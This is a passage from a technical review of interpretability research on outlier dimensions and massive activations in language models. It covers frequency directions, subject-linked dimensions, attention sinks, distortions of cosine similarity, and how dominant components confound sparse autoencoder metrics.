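They also cite Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that BERT recovers fully if researchers remove its outliers before fine-tuning instead of after it. This limits how specialised these dimensions can be, because other dimensions can learn to do whatever the outliers were doing for the task.

### Word frequency as a direction

Two studies from 2026 found that models represent word frequency along a direction, which combines many dimensions. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction that the unembedding matrix maps to scores matching each token's frequency in ordinary text. They found a good match in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. The match was poor in untrained models, so training creates the direction.

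They then measured how much each prediction depends on this direction. A value of 1 means word frequency has its full influence, 0 means it has none, and a negative value means the model lowers the scores of common words. The value is high at the start of a passage and falls as the passage continues. It rises again if the text switches to another article, and it stays high throughout if the words are in random order. This fits the suggestion that a model with little usable context falls back on common words, as BERT may do without its outliers.

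Changing the value also changes the output. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got 87.7% of 1,536 school mathematics problems right. Reducing its reliance on the direction to 65% of normal removed about 27 of its 189 errors, while increasing the reliance made the model less accurate. The researchers tried many scaling factors and reported the best. When they repeated the experiment on nine models, the best setting helped in all of them, but the gain was statistically significant in only two. The evidence that the direction matters for mathematics is moderate, and weaker than the evidence that it carries word frequency.

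Macocco and colleagues found that outliers push for common words almost regardless of context, which seems to contradict a direction whose influence falls as context grows. Both findings could hold if the outliers supply a fixed part of the direction and the other dimensions supply a varying part that increasingly cancels it. The split used for word scores would test this, because a representation's position along a direction is also a sum over dimensions. If this is right, measuring how much word frequency influenced a particular prediction requires the whole direction, because the outliers alone would give nearly the same answer every time.

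Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found something similar in a model with a different design. It has one layer and keeps everything it has read so far in a single list of 2,496 numbers, plus a separate memory. The average of this list over many texts is a large, stable offset. The model's output step, applied to this average alone, favours "the", "and", "to", the comma and similar tokens, and the resulting scores correlate with word frequencies at 0.46. Wang did not remove the offset to test its effect, and so doesn't claim that it causes anything. The result suggests that a built-in preference for common words isn't limited to standard language models or to outlier dimensions.

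### Dimensions that respond to a subject

Roh and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B on MMLU, an exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Using 50 questions per subject, they set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and measured the model's accuracy. Most dimensions made little difference, but zeroing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered Gemma's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.0% on average, and Qwen's from 73.3% to 22.0%.

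Roh and colleagues also looked at which tokens produce the highest values in the largest dimensions. In Gemma, dimension 2106 is high on "ATP", "NAD" and "phosphorylation" in a question about how cells obtain energy, and on "acids" and "glycerol" in a question about fats. Dimension 1046 responds to digits and mathematical symbols. Dimension 334, the largest in both biology and mathematics, is high on "biology" in biology questions and on "mathematics" in mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-8B has a dimension that behaves like 334. They conclude that these dimensions are specialised units that encode knowledge of a subject.

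The token lists show that the dimensions carry information about a subject, but the values are less clear-cut than the lists suggest. In the question about fats, dimension 334 has a value of 148 on "lipids" and 121 on an ordinary "the". It is high everywhere and somewhat higher on words related to the topic. In a question about the area of a triangle, dimension 1046 peaks at 0.4, on the digit 2. Roh and colleagues ranked dimensions by absolute size, so to rank highly, 1046 must be well below zero on most words and close to zero on digits. You could still use it to find the digits, but "strongly activates" is a misleading description of a value near zero.

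### Lost knowledge or a lost constant

Luck explains only a small part of the large drops. Roh and colleagues chose the worst dimension for each subject after seeing the results on the same 50 questions. One answer is worth two points on such a small set, so the worst of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would look harmful even if none of them mattered. But in a separate test, the team ranked dimensions by size on a different set of 50 questions, without looking at accuracy. Zeroing the largest dimension then lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in Gemma and 37.6 in Qwen. The damage in Qwen is concentrated in very few dimensions. Zeroing the second largest lowered its accuracy by 49.9 points, while zeroing the fifth largest lowered it by only 0.2.

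It is harder to say what the model has lost. Qwen's 22.0% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Picking the worst result for each subject may have pushed the figure slightly below chance, or the damaged model may sometimes have failed to give a usable answer. The figure is an average over all 57 subjects, from law to chemistry. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology would still do well in law. A score at or below guessing in every kind of subject looks like general failure rather than the loss of one specialised ability.

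Dimension 334 in Gemma suggests a reason. Its value is about 2,044 on the special token that opens every text, compared with 100 to 150 on most of the words that Roh and colleagues list. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first token can't depend on what follows. The dimension's most extreme value is therefore the same in biology and mathematics questions, although the dimension supposedly marks the subject. The next highest value, 326, is on the first word, "The", and is also the same across questions because they all open with the same instruction.

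Zeroing dimension 334 removes both the subject signal and this enormous fixed value. Sun and colleagues (2026) describe such values as acting like built-in constants, and Gemma seems to need the token that produces them. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2B has massive activations only when the input includes the opening token, at any position. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) confirms that removing the token eliminates them, and reports that every Gemma model tested then predicts text less well. So Gemma's drop on MMLU may come from losing the constant, while its knowledge of biology remains intact. One test would be to zero dimension 334 everywhere except at the opening token. If accuracy stays near 56%, losing the constant caused the drop.

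In a similar case, a general failure looked like the loss of one skill. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a Qwen model with about 1.35 million units inside its feed-forward blocks. These units are intermediate values within a block, not dimensions of the representation. Switching off the 12 that mattered most on a set of mathematics problems cut accuracy on school mathematics from 35.9% to 0.8%, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%. Attention to the opening token also dropped by about 70% in the middle layers, and the model could no longer write a long answer without repeating itself or producing garbled text. This hurt its mathematics scores far more because a mathematics solution is a long answer, while a multiple-choice question needs only one letter.

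The two studies are only partly comparable, because Roh and colleagues saw performance collapse on multiple-choice questions, the kind on which performance held up in the other study. Removing a massive activation from every layer might do more damage than a 70% loss of attention, or the collapse might have a different cause. In both cases, the drop in the score did not show what the model had lost.

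The evidence for specialisation is better in dimensions below the top two. Roh and colleagues compared zeroing a dimension that ranked highly for the subject being tested with zeroing one of the same rank for another, randomly chosen subject. At rank 3, zeroing the tested subject's dimension lowered Gemma's score by 5.2 points, while zeroing the other subject's lowered it by 1.9. At rank 10, the drops were 3.4 and 1.8 points. The comparison starts at rank 3, so it leaves out the dimensions that cause the largest drops. It supports a subject-specific effect of two to three points, far smaller than we would expect if a whole subject were stored in one place.

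The team also tried to improve Gemma's answers by adjusting the dimensions they had identified. For each subject, they subtracted the average representation on questions the model got wrong from the average on questions it got right, and added a multiple of the difference while the model worked on new questions. Adjusting only the largest dimensions raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 points for adjusting all of them. This method is gentler than deletion, and general damage to the model can't easily explain an improvement. But the 3.1-point gain was measured on the same questions used to choose the best settings for each subject, and the restricted method had an extra setting to choose, the number of dimensions to adjust. With that number fixed at 100, the gain was 1.47 points, compared with 1.51 for adjusting all dimensions. With 500, it was 2.07 points, or about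 one more correct answer in every 50 questions.

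## The view that the largest values matter as constants

Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that massive activations, the few enormous values that appear in fixed dimensions at a few tokens, are indispensable to a model but contain almost no information about the text. On this view, a huge value works like the constant b in a classification head. The model's other weights depend on it, but it doesn't help the model distinguish between texts.

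### Setting the values to zero and to their average

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the largest massive activation averages 2,557 across 100 long texts, with a standard deviation of 141. The next largest averages −1,507, with a standard deviation of 83. In both cases, the standard deviation is about 5.5% of the activation's average size. A value of median size in the same representation is about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the value itself.

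The team overwrote the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. They judged the damage partly by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a version that had learned nothing and gave each one the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. The team also measured zero-shot accuracy, which is accuracy without worked examples in the prompt, on five sets of questions about everyday reasoning, reading and school science.

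| Edit | Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the question sets offer two answers and the other two mostly offer four, so random guessing would score about 40%. Setting at most four numbers to zero therefore reduces the model to guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values instead did not lower performance.

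Zeroing removes both the large value and its variation between texts, while replacing the value with its average removes only the variation. The model collapses after zeroing but not after averaging, so it needs a large value in that place but does not need that value to vary between texts. Zero is also 18 standard deviations below the usual 2,557, far outside the range that the later layers learned to handle.

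The spread of 141 is about 700 times the size of a median value, so it could still carry information. A probe might well recover something from it, such as which word comes first. But the averaging test shows that the model doesn't need this information for the tasks the team measured. Perplexity on two other collections of text rose by only 0.01 and 0.02. An average over many texts could hide a few on which the information matters, but that seems unlikely with increases this small.

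The design of Llama 2, like that of Gemma, also prevents a massive activation at the first token from depending on anything later in the text. If every text opens with the same special token, the value is always the same, and replacing it with its average changes nothing. Sun and colleagues left that token out, so their texts began with ordinary words and the replacement did change the values. Their test also covered massive activations at full stops, which could reflect the preceding words.

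Image models provide a stronger test, because each part of an image can influence every other part and nothing in the design forces a value to stay constant. Some of these models have registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In every layer, the team replaced each register's whole representation with its average over 10,000 images. Object recognition accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each of four model sizes.

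### The same test on more models

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the tests of setting the largest values to zero or to their average on many more language models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for ten of them, with the special opening token included.

| Model | No edit | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
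| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Zeroing the massive activations destroys the performance of the first four models, badly damages that of the next two and has little or no effect on the rest. In GPT-2 it changes perplexity by less than 1%. One OLMo 2 model has no massive activations. The claim that models need these values is therefore true of only some models.

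The claim that the values act as constants holds up much better, because replacing them with their averages did no harm in any model in the table. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because every text began with the same token, so only the values at later tokens could vary.

The researchers did not find a reliable way to predict which models zeroing would harm. Zeroing tends to do the most damage in models whose massive activations appear abruptly in the early layers, stay level and vanish abruptly near the end, but Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern. Removing only the massive activations raises Gemma-2-2B's perplexity more than twelvefold, which makes it more likely that the loss of a constant lowered Gemma's exam scores in Roh and colleagues' experiment.

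### How a huge value becomes a constant

A model creates the value in its early layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same transformation to it whatever text follows. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also attributes the first position's special role partly to this lack of mixing with other tokens. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text, and over 98% of the tokens developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations too, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

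An early feed-forward block then amplifies the result. In Llama 2 7B, the number it writes into an affected dimension is roughly

λ · (s · h)²

where h is the normalised representation entering the block, s is a direction fixed by the block's weights and λ is a large constant. If a token matches s twice as closely, the output is four times as large. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they become extreme together and in almost fixed proportions. Later blocks add very little to these dimensions, so the values stay almost level through the middle of the model.

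Normalisation turns a representation containing this huge value into a nearly fixed one. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and its normalisation step divides a representation by the square root of its average squared value. If two dimensions hold 2,557 and −1,507 and the others are tiny, the divisor is about 46.4. The two large values become 55.1 and −32.5, and an ordinary 0.2 becomes 0.004. If both large values were 5% higher, the divisor would be too, and the two results would stay the same. Variation that the two dimensions share therefore disappears before the next block uses the representation, which would explain why the spread of 141 doesn't matter. Normalisation also removes almost everything that distinguished the token from others, since that information was in the other 4,094 dimensions.

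Attention blocks then use this fixed representation. Each block contains several attention heads. A head compares the current token with itself and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to combine vectors computed from those tokens. The weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other common models.

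The output of a head at any token splits into two sums:

head output = (weighted vectors from sink tokens) + (weighted vectors from all other tokens)

Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted both parts for Llama 2 7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The part from the sink tokens was nearly the same at every position and looked very similar for other texts, so the head was in effect adding a constant.

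Su and colleagues describe another explanation, in which a sink lets a head add almost nothing to the output. The vectors that heads take from sink tokens are often very small, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can put its weight there. This is compatible with the constant, which would be small in those heads. Sun and colleagues (2026) add that heads use sinks to adjust their output to the context. The vector at the sink stays the same, but the weight a head puts on it can depend on the text. Changes in the model's output can therefore involve a massive activation even though its value never changes.

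A single dimension can also control whether the constant appears. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* identifies one such dimension in each of six models, at the input to the early feed-forward block. In a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, it is dimension 894, with a value of about 8.8 at the first token. When the researchers replaced this value with a range of others in ten sentences, the first token's average share of attention in the next layer stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5 and fell to about 46% at −7.5 and below.

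The share was still 89% when the dimension was set to zero, so the attention sink doesn't depend on the dimension's usual value of 8.8. The sink weakened only when the researchers pushed the dimension well below zero. This is still good evidence that one dimension can have a large effect on a model's internal workings, but the effect is to turn a constant on or off, not to choose between "positive" and "negative".

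### Models that get their constant another way

If massive activations form because they serve as a constant, a model with another source for that constant should not develop them. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this by training three versions of GPT-2. One was standard, one had an extra token at the start of every text, and one had, in every attention head, an extra learned slot that could receive attention without belonging to any token. All three predicted text equally well, but only the version with the extra slots had no massive activations.

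*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* confirmed that the slots work in GPT-2, although the modified model did worse on a test of everyday reasoning. They failed in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Rescaling the weights during training worked much better, cutting the largest activation to 235 while average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.5%. The need for a constant in attention may explain the massive activations in GPT-2, but the Llama-style model kept them even when the slots could supply that constant.

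Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the design or training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model one part at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Each dimension squashed separately instead of normalised | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
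| A learned gate that can turn each head down | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions with a short context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Attention sinks therefore do not require enormous values, and a model with few sinks can still have such values. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found a similar separation in other designs, including one in which a gate halved the largest values without clearly changing how much attention the first token received. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that in models that combine standard attention with a kind that takes less compute, sink tokens rank lower and less consistently by the size of their values than in models with standard attention alone.

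Massive activations are indispensable to Llama 2 because the rest of its weights developed alongside them. But a model trained with a different design can predict text just as well without such large values.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that models need the outliers more than this suggests. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters that keep two lists of numbers for each token. Layers can overwrite one list as working space but can only add to the other, and by the end of training the model reads its output from this protected list alone. The protected list in the 290-million-parameter model still contained an outlier, in dimension 22, which was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on adding to the protected list raised this ratio to 4.7. These results suggest that outliers don't arise only because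 a single list normally has to serve as both working space and the source of the output.

This is weak evidence that the model needs the outlier. Dimension 22 was also the main outlier in the working list, and the step that passes material from the working list to the protected list starts training as an exact copy, so the model may have carried the outlier over. Vemula did not set the values to zero or to their average, so the experiment doesn't show whether the output depends on them. The outliers were also far milder than the massive activations in Llama 2. In Vemula's standard comparison model, the main outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere. Each result comes from a single training run.

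### A role shared by several dimensions

The particular dimensions that hold the constant are arbitrary. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds. No dimension was among the three largest at the sink token in more than one version. Within one training run, the top three settled after about 4,000 of the 143,000 steps.

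These dimensions also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Removing all three together lowered it by 8 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much. The three accounted for 55% of the token's total squared size at that step and 99% by the end of training, so removing them together from the finished model might have a larger effect.

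### Outlier dimensions that vary from text to text

This view applies to values that hardly change, not to the principal outlier dimensions of fine-tuned classifiers, which Rudman and colleagues selected because they vary so much. Setting such a dimension to its average would erase the differences that the one-number rule uses, so the harmless result in Llama 2 is no reason to expect the same in these classifiers.

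The two kinds of value also occur in different places. Massive activations appear mainly at the first token and in the middle layers, while GPT-2's classification head reads the final token in the last layer. BERT's head reads the first token, but that token's representation can depend on every word of the review. A single dimension can also hold both kinds of value. Gemma's dimension 334, for example, has a fixed value at the first token and smaller, varying values at later words.

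## The view that dominant dimensions distort measurements more than they move the model

A dimension with very large values can seem important to researchers even if the model hardly uses it. Many common measurements give each dimension influence in proportion to the size of its values, while the model multiplies each dimension by learned weights, which can be tiny. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, argued that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of similarity without dominating the model's behaviour.

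### Cosine similarity by dimension

Cosine similarity is a standard way to compare two representations. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| · |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The numerator is a sum over dimensions, so dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|) to the total.

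The representations (1, 2, −1) and (2, −1, 1) are slightly dissimilar, with a cosine similarity of −0.17. Adding a fourth dimension with the value 20 to both raises the similarity to 0.98. If the fourth value is instead 20 in one and −20 in the other, the similarity is −0.99. In both cases, the fourth dimension supplies practically all of the similarity score.

Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a 2019 model that learns to predict the words of a text in varying orders. They compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens. The table also includes Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed list of numbers.

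| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the largest contributor | r² after removing it | r² after removing the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
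| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layer 11 of XLNet, any two words look almost identical, and a single dimension accounts for 99.6% of the similarity. In the last layer, dimension 667 contributes the most. Its average value is 180, while the other 767 dimensions average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large constant in one dimension would be enough to produce a high average similarity by pushing every pair towards 1, but the differences between pairs would still come from the other dimensions. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimension that contributed most, recalculated every similarity and compared the new values with the old ones. The r² in the table is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones account for. In XLNet's last layer it is 0.028, so the other 767 dimensions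 give almost no indication of which pairs score as similar on the full measure.

In GPT-2, by contrast, the largest contributor supplies 76% of the average similarity, but removing it leaves an r² of 0.819, so it acts mostly as a constant. The r² falls to 0.232 only when the next two dimensions are also removed. The figures for removing three dimensions may be wrong, because the paper reports identical figures for removing five in every layer of all four language models.

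The findings for Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two representations, are similar. In GPT-2's ninth layer, removing the three dimensions with the most variance leaves an r² of 0.002. The published distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine results to three decimals in every layer, so they were probably copied by mistake. The GPT-2 and BERT results don't have this problem.

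### The effect on the predicted words

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the same dimensions dominate the model's output. They set one dimension at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Each p is the probability of a token before the edit and each q is its probability afterwards. If nothing changes, the result is 0. If a model gives two tokens equal probability and the edit shifts the odds to 60:40, the result is 0.02; a shift to 90:10 gives 0.51. Accuracy could miss such changes, because a token's probability can fall a lot while the token still ranks first.

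The team averaged the result over 10,000 predictions and compared each dimension's share of the total effect with its share of cosine similarity. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

The formula for word scores shows how a huge value can have little effect. If a dimension has a value of 180 and a weight of 0.01 for every token in the vocabulary, it adds 1.8 to every score, which doesn't change the probabilities. Cosine similarity doesn't use these weights, so the full 180 affects the measurement.

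The paper also reports that removing a rogue dimension often changes the predictions more than removing an ordinary one. It therefore claims that rogue dimensions have some influence, but far less than their size suggests. This claim covers only late layers and one dimension at a time. Researchers who disabled BERT's outliers throughout the model found that doing so severely damaged it.

Timkey and van Schijndel's result for GPT-2 is compatible with that of Rudman and colleagues. Timkey and van Schijndel tested pre-trained models on word prediction, and a new classification head need not have small weights where the word-prediction head did. A dimension could therefore have almost no effect on the predicted next word and still decide whether a fine-tuned model calls a review positive.

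### Putting every dimension on the same scale

The remedy that worked best is standardisation. For each dimension, the researcher subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Every dimension then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the four-dimensional example, suppose the last dimension has a mean of 20 and the others are already standardized. Both of its values of 20 become 0, and the similarity returns to −0.17.

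To test whether this improves the measure, Timkey and van Schijndel used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human similarity ratings. They averaged each word's representation over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation brought the models' similarities closer to the human ratings in nearly every layer, with the early layers of BERT as the main exception. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary so much that they still dominate after centring.

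After standardisation, similarities from the last layers agreed with human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers did. Earlier studies had found poor agreement in the last layers and concluded that these layers lose information about word meaning, but the information was in dimensions that the unstandardised measure barely counted. This is the paper's best evidence that the original measurements were misleading. Standardisation gives every dimension equal weight, which the model does not, so a standardised similarity still doesn't show what the model uses in its computations.

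How much standardisation matters depends on the model and the data. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardisation and found rank correlations mostly between 0.86 and 0.98, where 1 would mean no change in order. The correlation fell to 0.65 for Llama 2 on one set of English sentences. A high average similarity also may not always come from a few dimensions. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that random words have similar representations in a multilingual version of BERT, but found no rogue dimensions there. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) did find outlier dimensions in that model.

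Many researchers now routinely correct for outliers. Before comparing representations, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five dimensions with the highest variance, and *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) cuts off values beyond the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### How one token creates a dominant direction

A massive activation can distort a measurement even if it never changes from text to text. Suppose 1 token in 100 has the value 3,000 in some dimension and the other 99 have 0. The mean is 30 and the variance across tokens is 89,100. If all the other dimensions together have a variance of 900, this dimension accounts for 99% of the total. The large variance reflects only the difference between that token and the rest.

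*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) represented each text by averaging over its tokens. In left-to-right models, this gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones, because a single early token dominated the average. The researchers therefore had to leave out the first position.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). Let M be the squared length of the first token's representation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The direction that captures the most squared length must capture at least M / (M + R) of the total. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first token's representation has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, that share is at least 99.99%, whatever the other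 99 tokens contain.

Dominant dimensions affect a common measure of how compressed a representation is. The measure, a form of entropy, is high when the squared length spreads over many directions and near 0 when it lies along one. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it normally falls to 0.02 bits. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first feed-forward block from adding its output to the first token, the measure stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. The edit also removed the attention sinks, so it changed how the model worked as well as the measurement.

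The researchers think the compression is useful to the model, partly because simple classifiers trained on middle layers often do better than those trained on early or late ones. They may be right, but the low entropy is weak evidence for this, because their proof implies that one huge token lowers the entropy even if the model doesn't compress the others at all. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) likewise reports that one or two directions seem to account for 50–90% of the variance in models with large middle-layer values, while it takes hundreds in models without them.

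### What a sparse autoencoder does

The most recent version of this argument concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking representations into parts that people can understand. A model may represent many more features of a text than it has dimensions, with only a few of them relevant to any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those features. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it, an encoder turns a representation into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder rebuilds the representation from that list:

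rebuilt x = mean + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature for the current token. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt representation as close as possible to the original. Researchers then read the texts where a feature is strong and try to work out what it represents.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, each autoencoder had 3,072 features, at most 64 of which could be non-zero for any token. They examined two standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, which are how much of the variance it explains and how much worse the model performs when a feature is missing.

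### A score of 99.96% that hides a third of the content

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds representations. It is easier to work with the part left unexplained:

unexplained share = total squared error / total squared distance from the mean

The first principal component is the direction along which the representations vary most. It can combine many dimensions, although massive activations often make it lie close to one or a few of them. Let w be its share of the variance. Delisle and Tan call everything outside this direction "content". The total error splits into two parts:

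unexplained total = w · (unexplained along the component) + (1 − w) · (unexplained content)

The autoencoders rebuild the dominant component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

unexplained content ≈ unexplained total × 1 / (1 − w)

The last factor, the dominance factor, is 1 / (1 − w), where w is the dominant component's share of the total variance. In GPT-2, w is 0.9685 and the factor is about 32, so an autoencoder that leaves only 0.44% of the total variance unexplained misses about 14% of the content. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, w is 0.9989 and the factor is about 890. The autoencoder explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the content.

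The formula agreed with the measured ratios to within 0.2%. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what the dominant component does in the model. Even if that component were essential, a score that gives it 99.89% of the weight would measure little else.

### Features that look important because they cancel

Researchers often rank an autoencoder's features by removing them one at a time from the rebuilt representation, passing the result to the rest of the model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. The top-ranked features should be the ones the model depends on most, and a second autoencoder trained on the same data from a different random start should learn them too.

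Delisle and Tan found instead that the most important features in GPT-2 were less likely to have a match in a second run than features chosen at random. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Two features counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The cause is that an autoencoder can rebuild the dominant component in many equally good ways. Suppose the component has a strength of 100 for some token. One feature that points exactly along it could supply the whole 100. Two features that point partly sideways, in opposite directions, would do just as well:

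| | Along the component | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 50 | 67 |
| Feature B | 50 | −67 |
| Both together | 100 | 0 |

Removing feature A leaves 50 along the component and −67 sideways. The original representation had no sideways part; one appears now because feature A no longer cancels feature B's. The predictions may get much worse, which will make feature A look important even though its sideways part represents nothing in the text. Another training run could use a different sideways direction, in which case the same feature would not appear again.

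To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each of GPT-2's top 50 features that was perpendicular to the dominant component. The increases in the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) added up to 4.71, compared with 4.83 for removing the whole features and 0.06 for removing only the parts along the component. Nearly all the apparent importance therefore came from broken cancellation. The results were similar in Qwen and two Pythia models.

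The features were also of little use for changing what a model writes. The researchers tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying five features from a sentence with a different subject. When they chose the five from the 50 that had looked most important, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Qwen and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. When they used a ranking that left out features leaning towards the dominant component, the rates rose to 9%, 4% and 32% respectively, which are still low.

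### Handling the dominant component separately

The fix is to subtract the dominant component from each representation, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add the component back before the model continues. Delisle and Tan call this a bypass. The table shows what share of the top 50 features recur in another run, with and without the bypass.

| Model | Dominant component's share of variance | Content missed | Top 50 recurring, standard | Top 50 recurring, bypass |
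|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 20.8% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

With the bypass, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recur in the affected models. The bypass also reduces the content missed, by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. Ranking only the features that don't lean towards the component works nearly as well for recurrence and needs no retraining.

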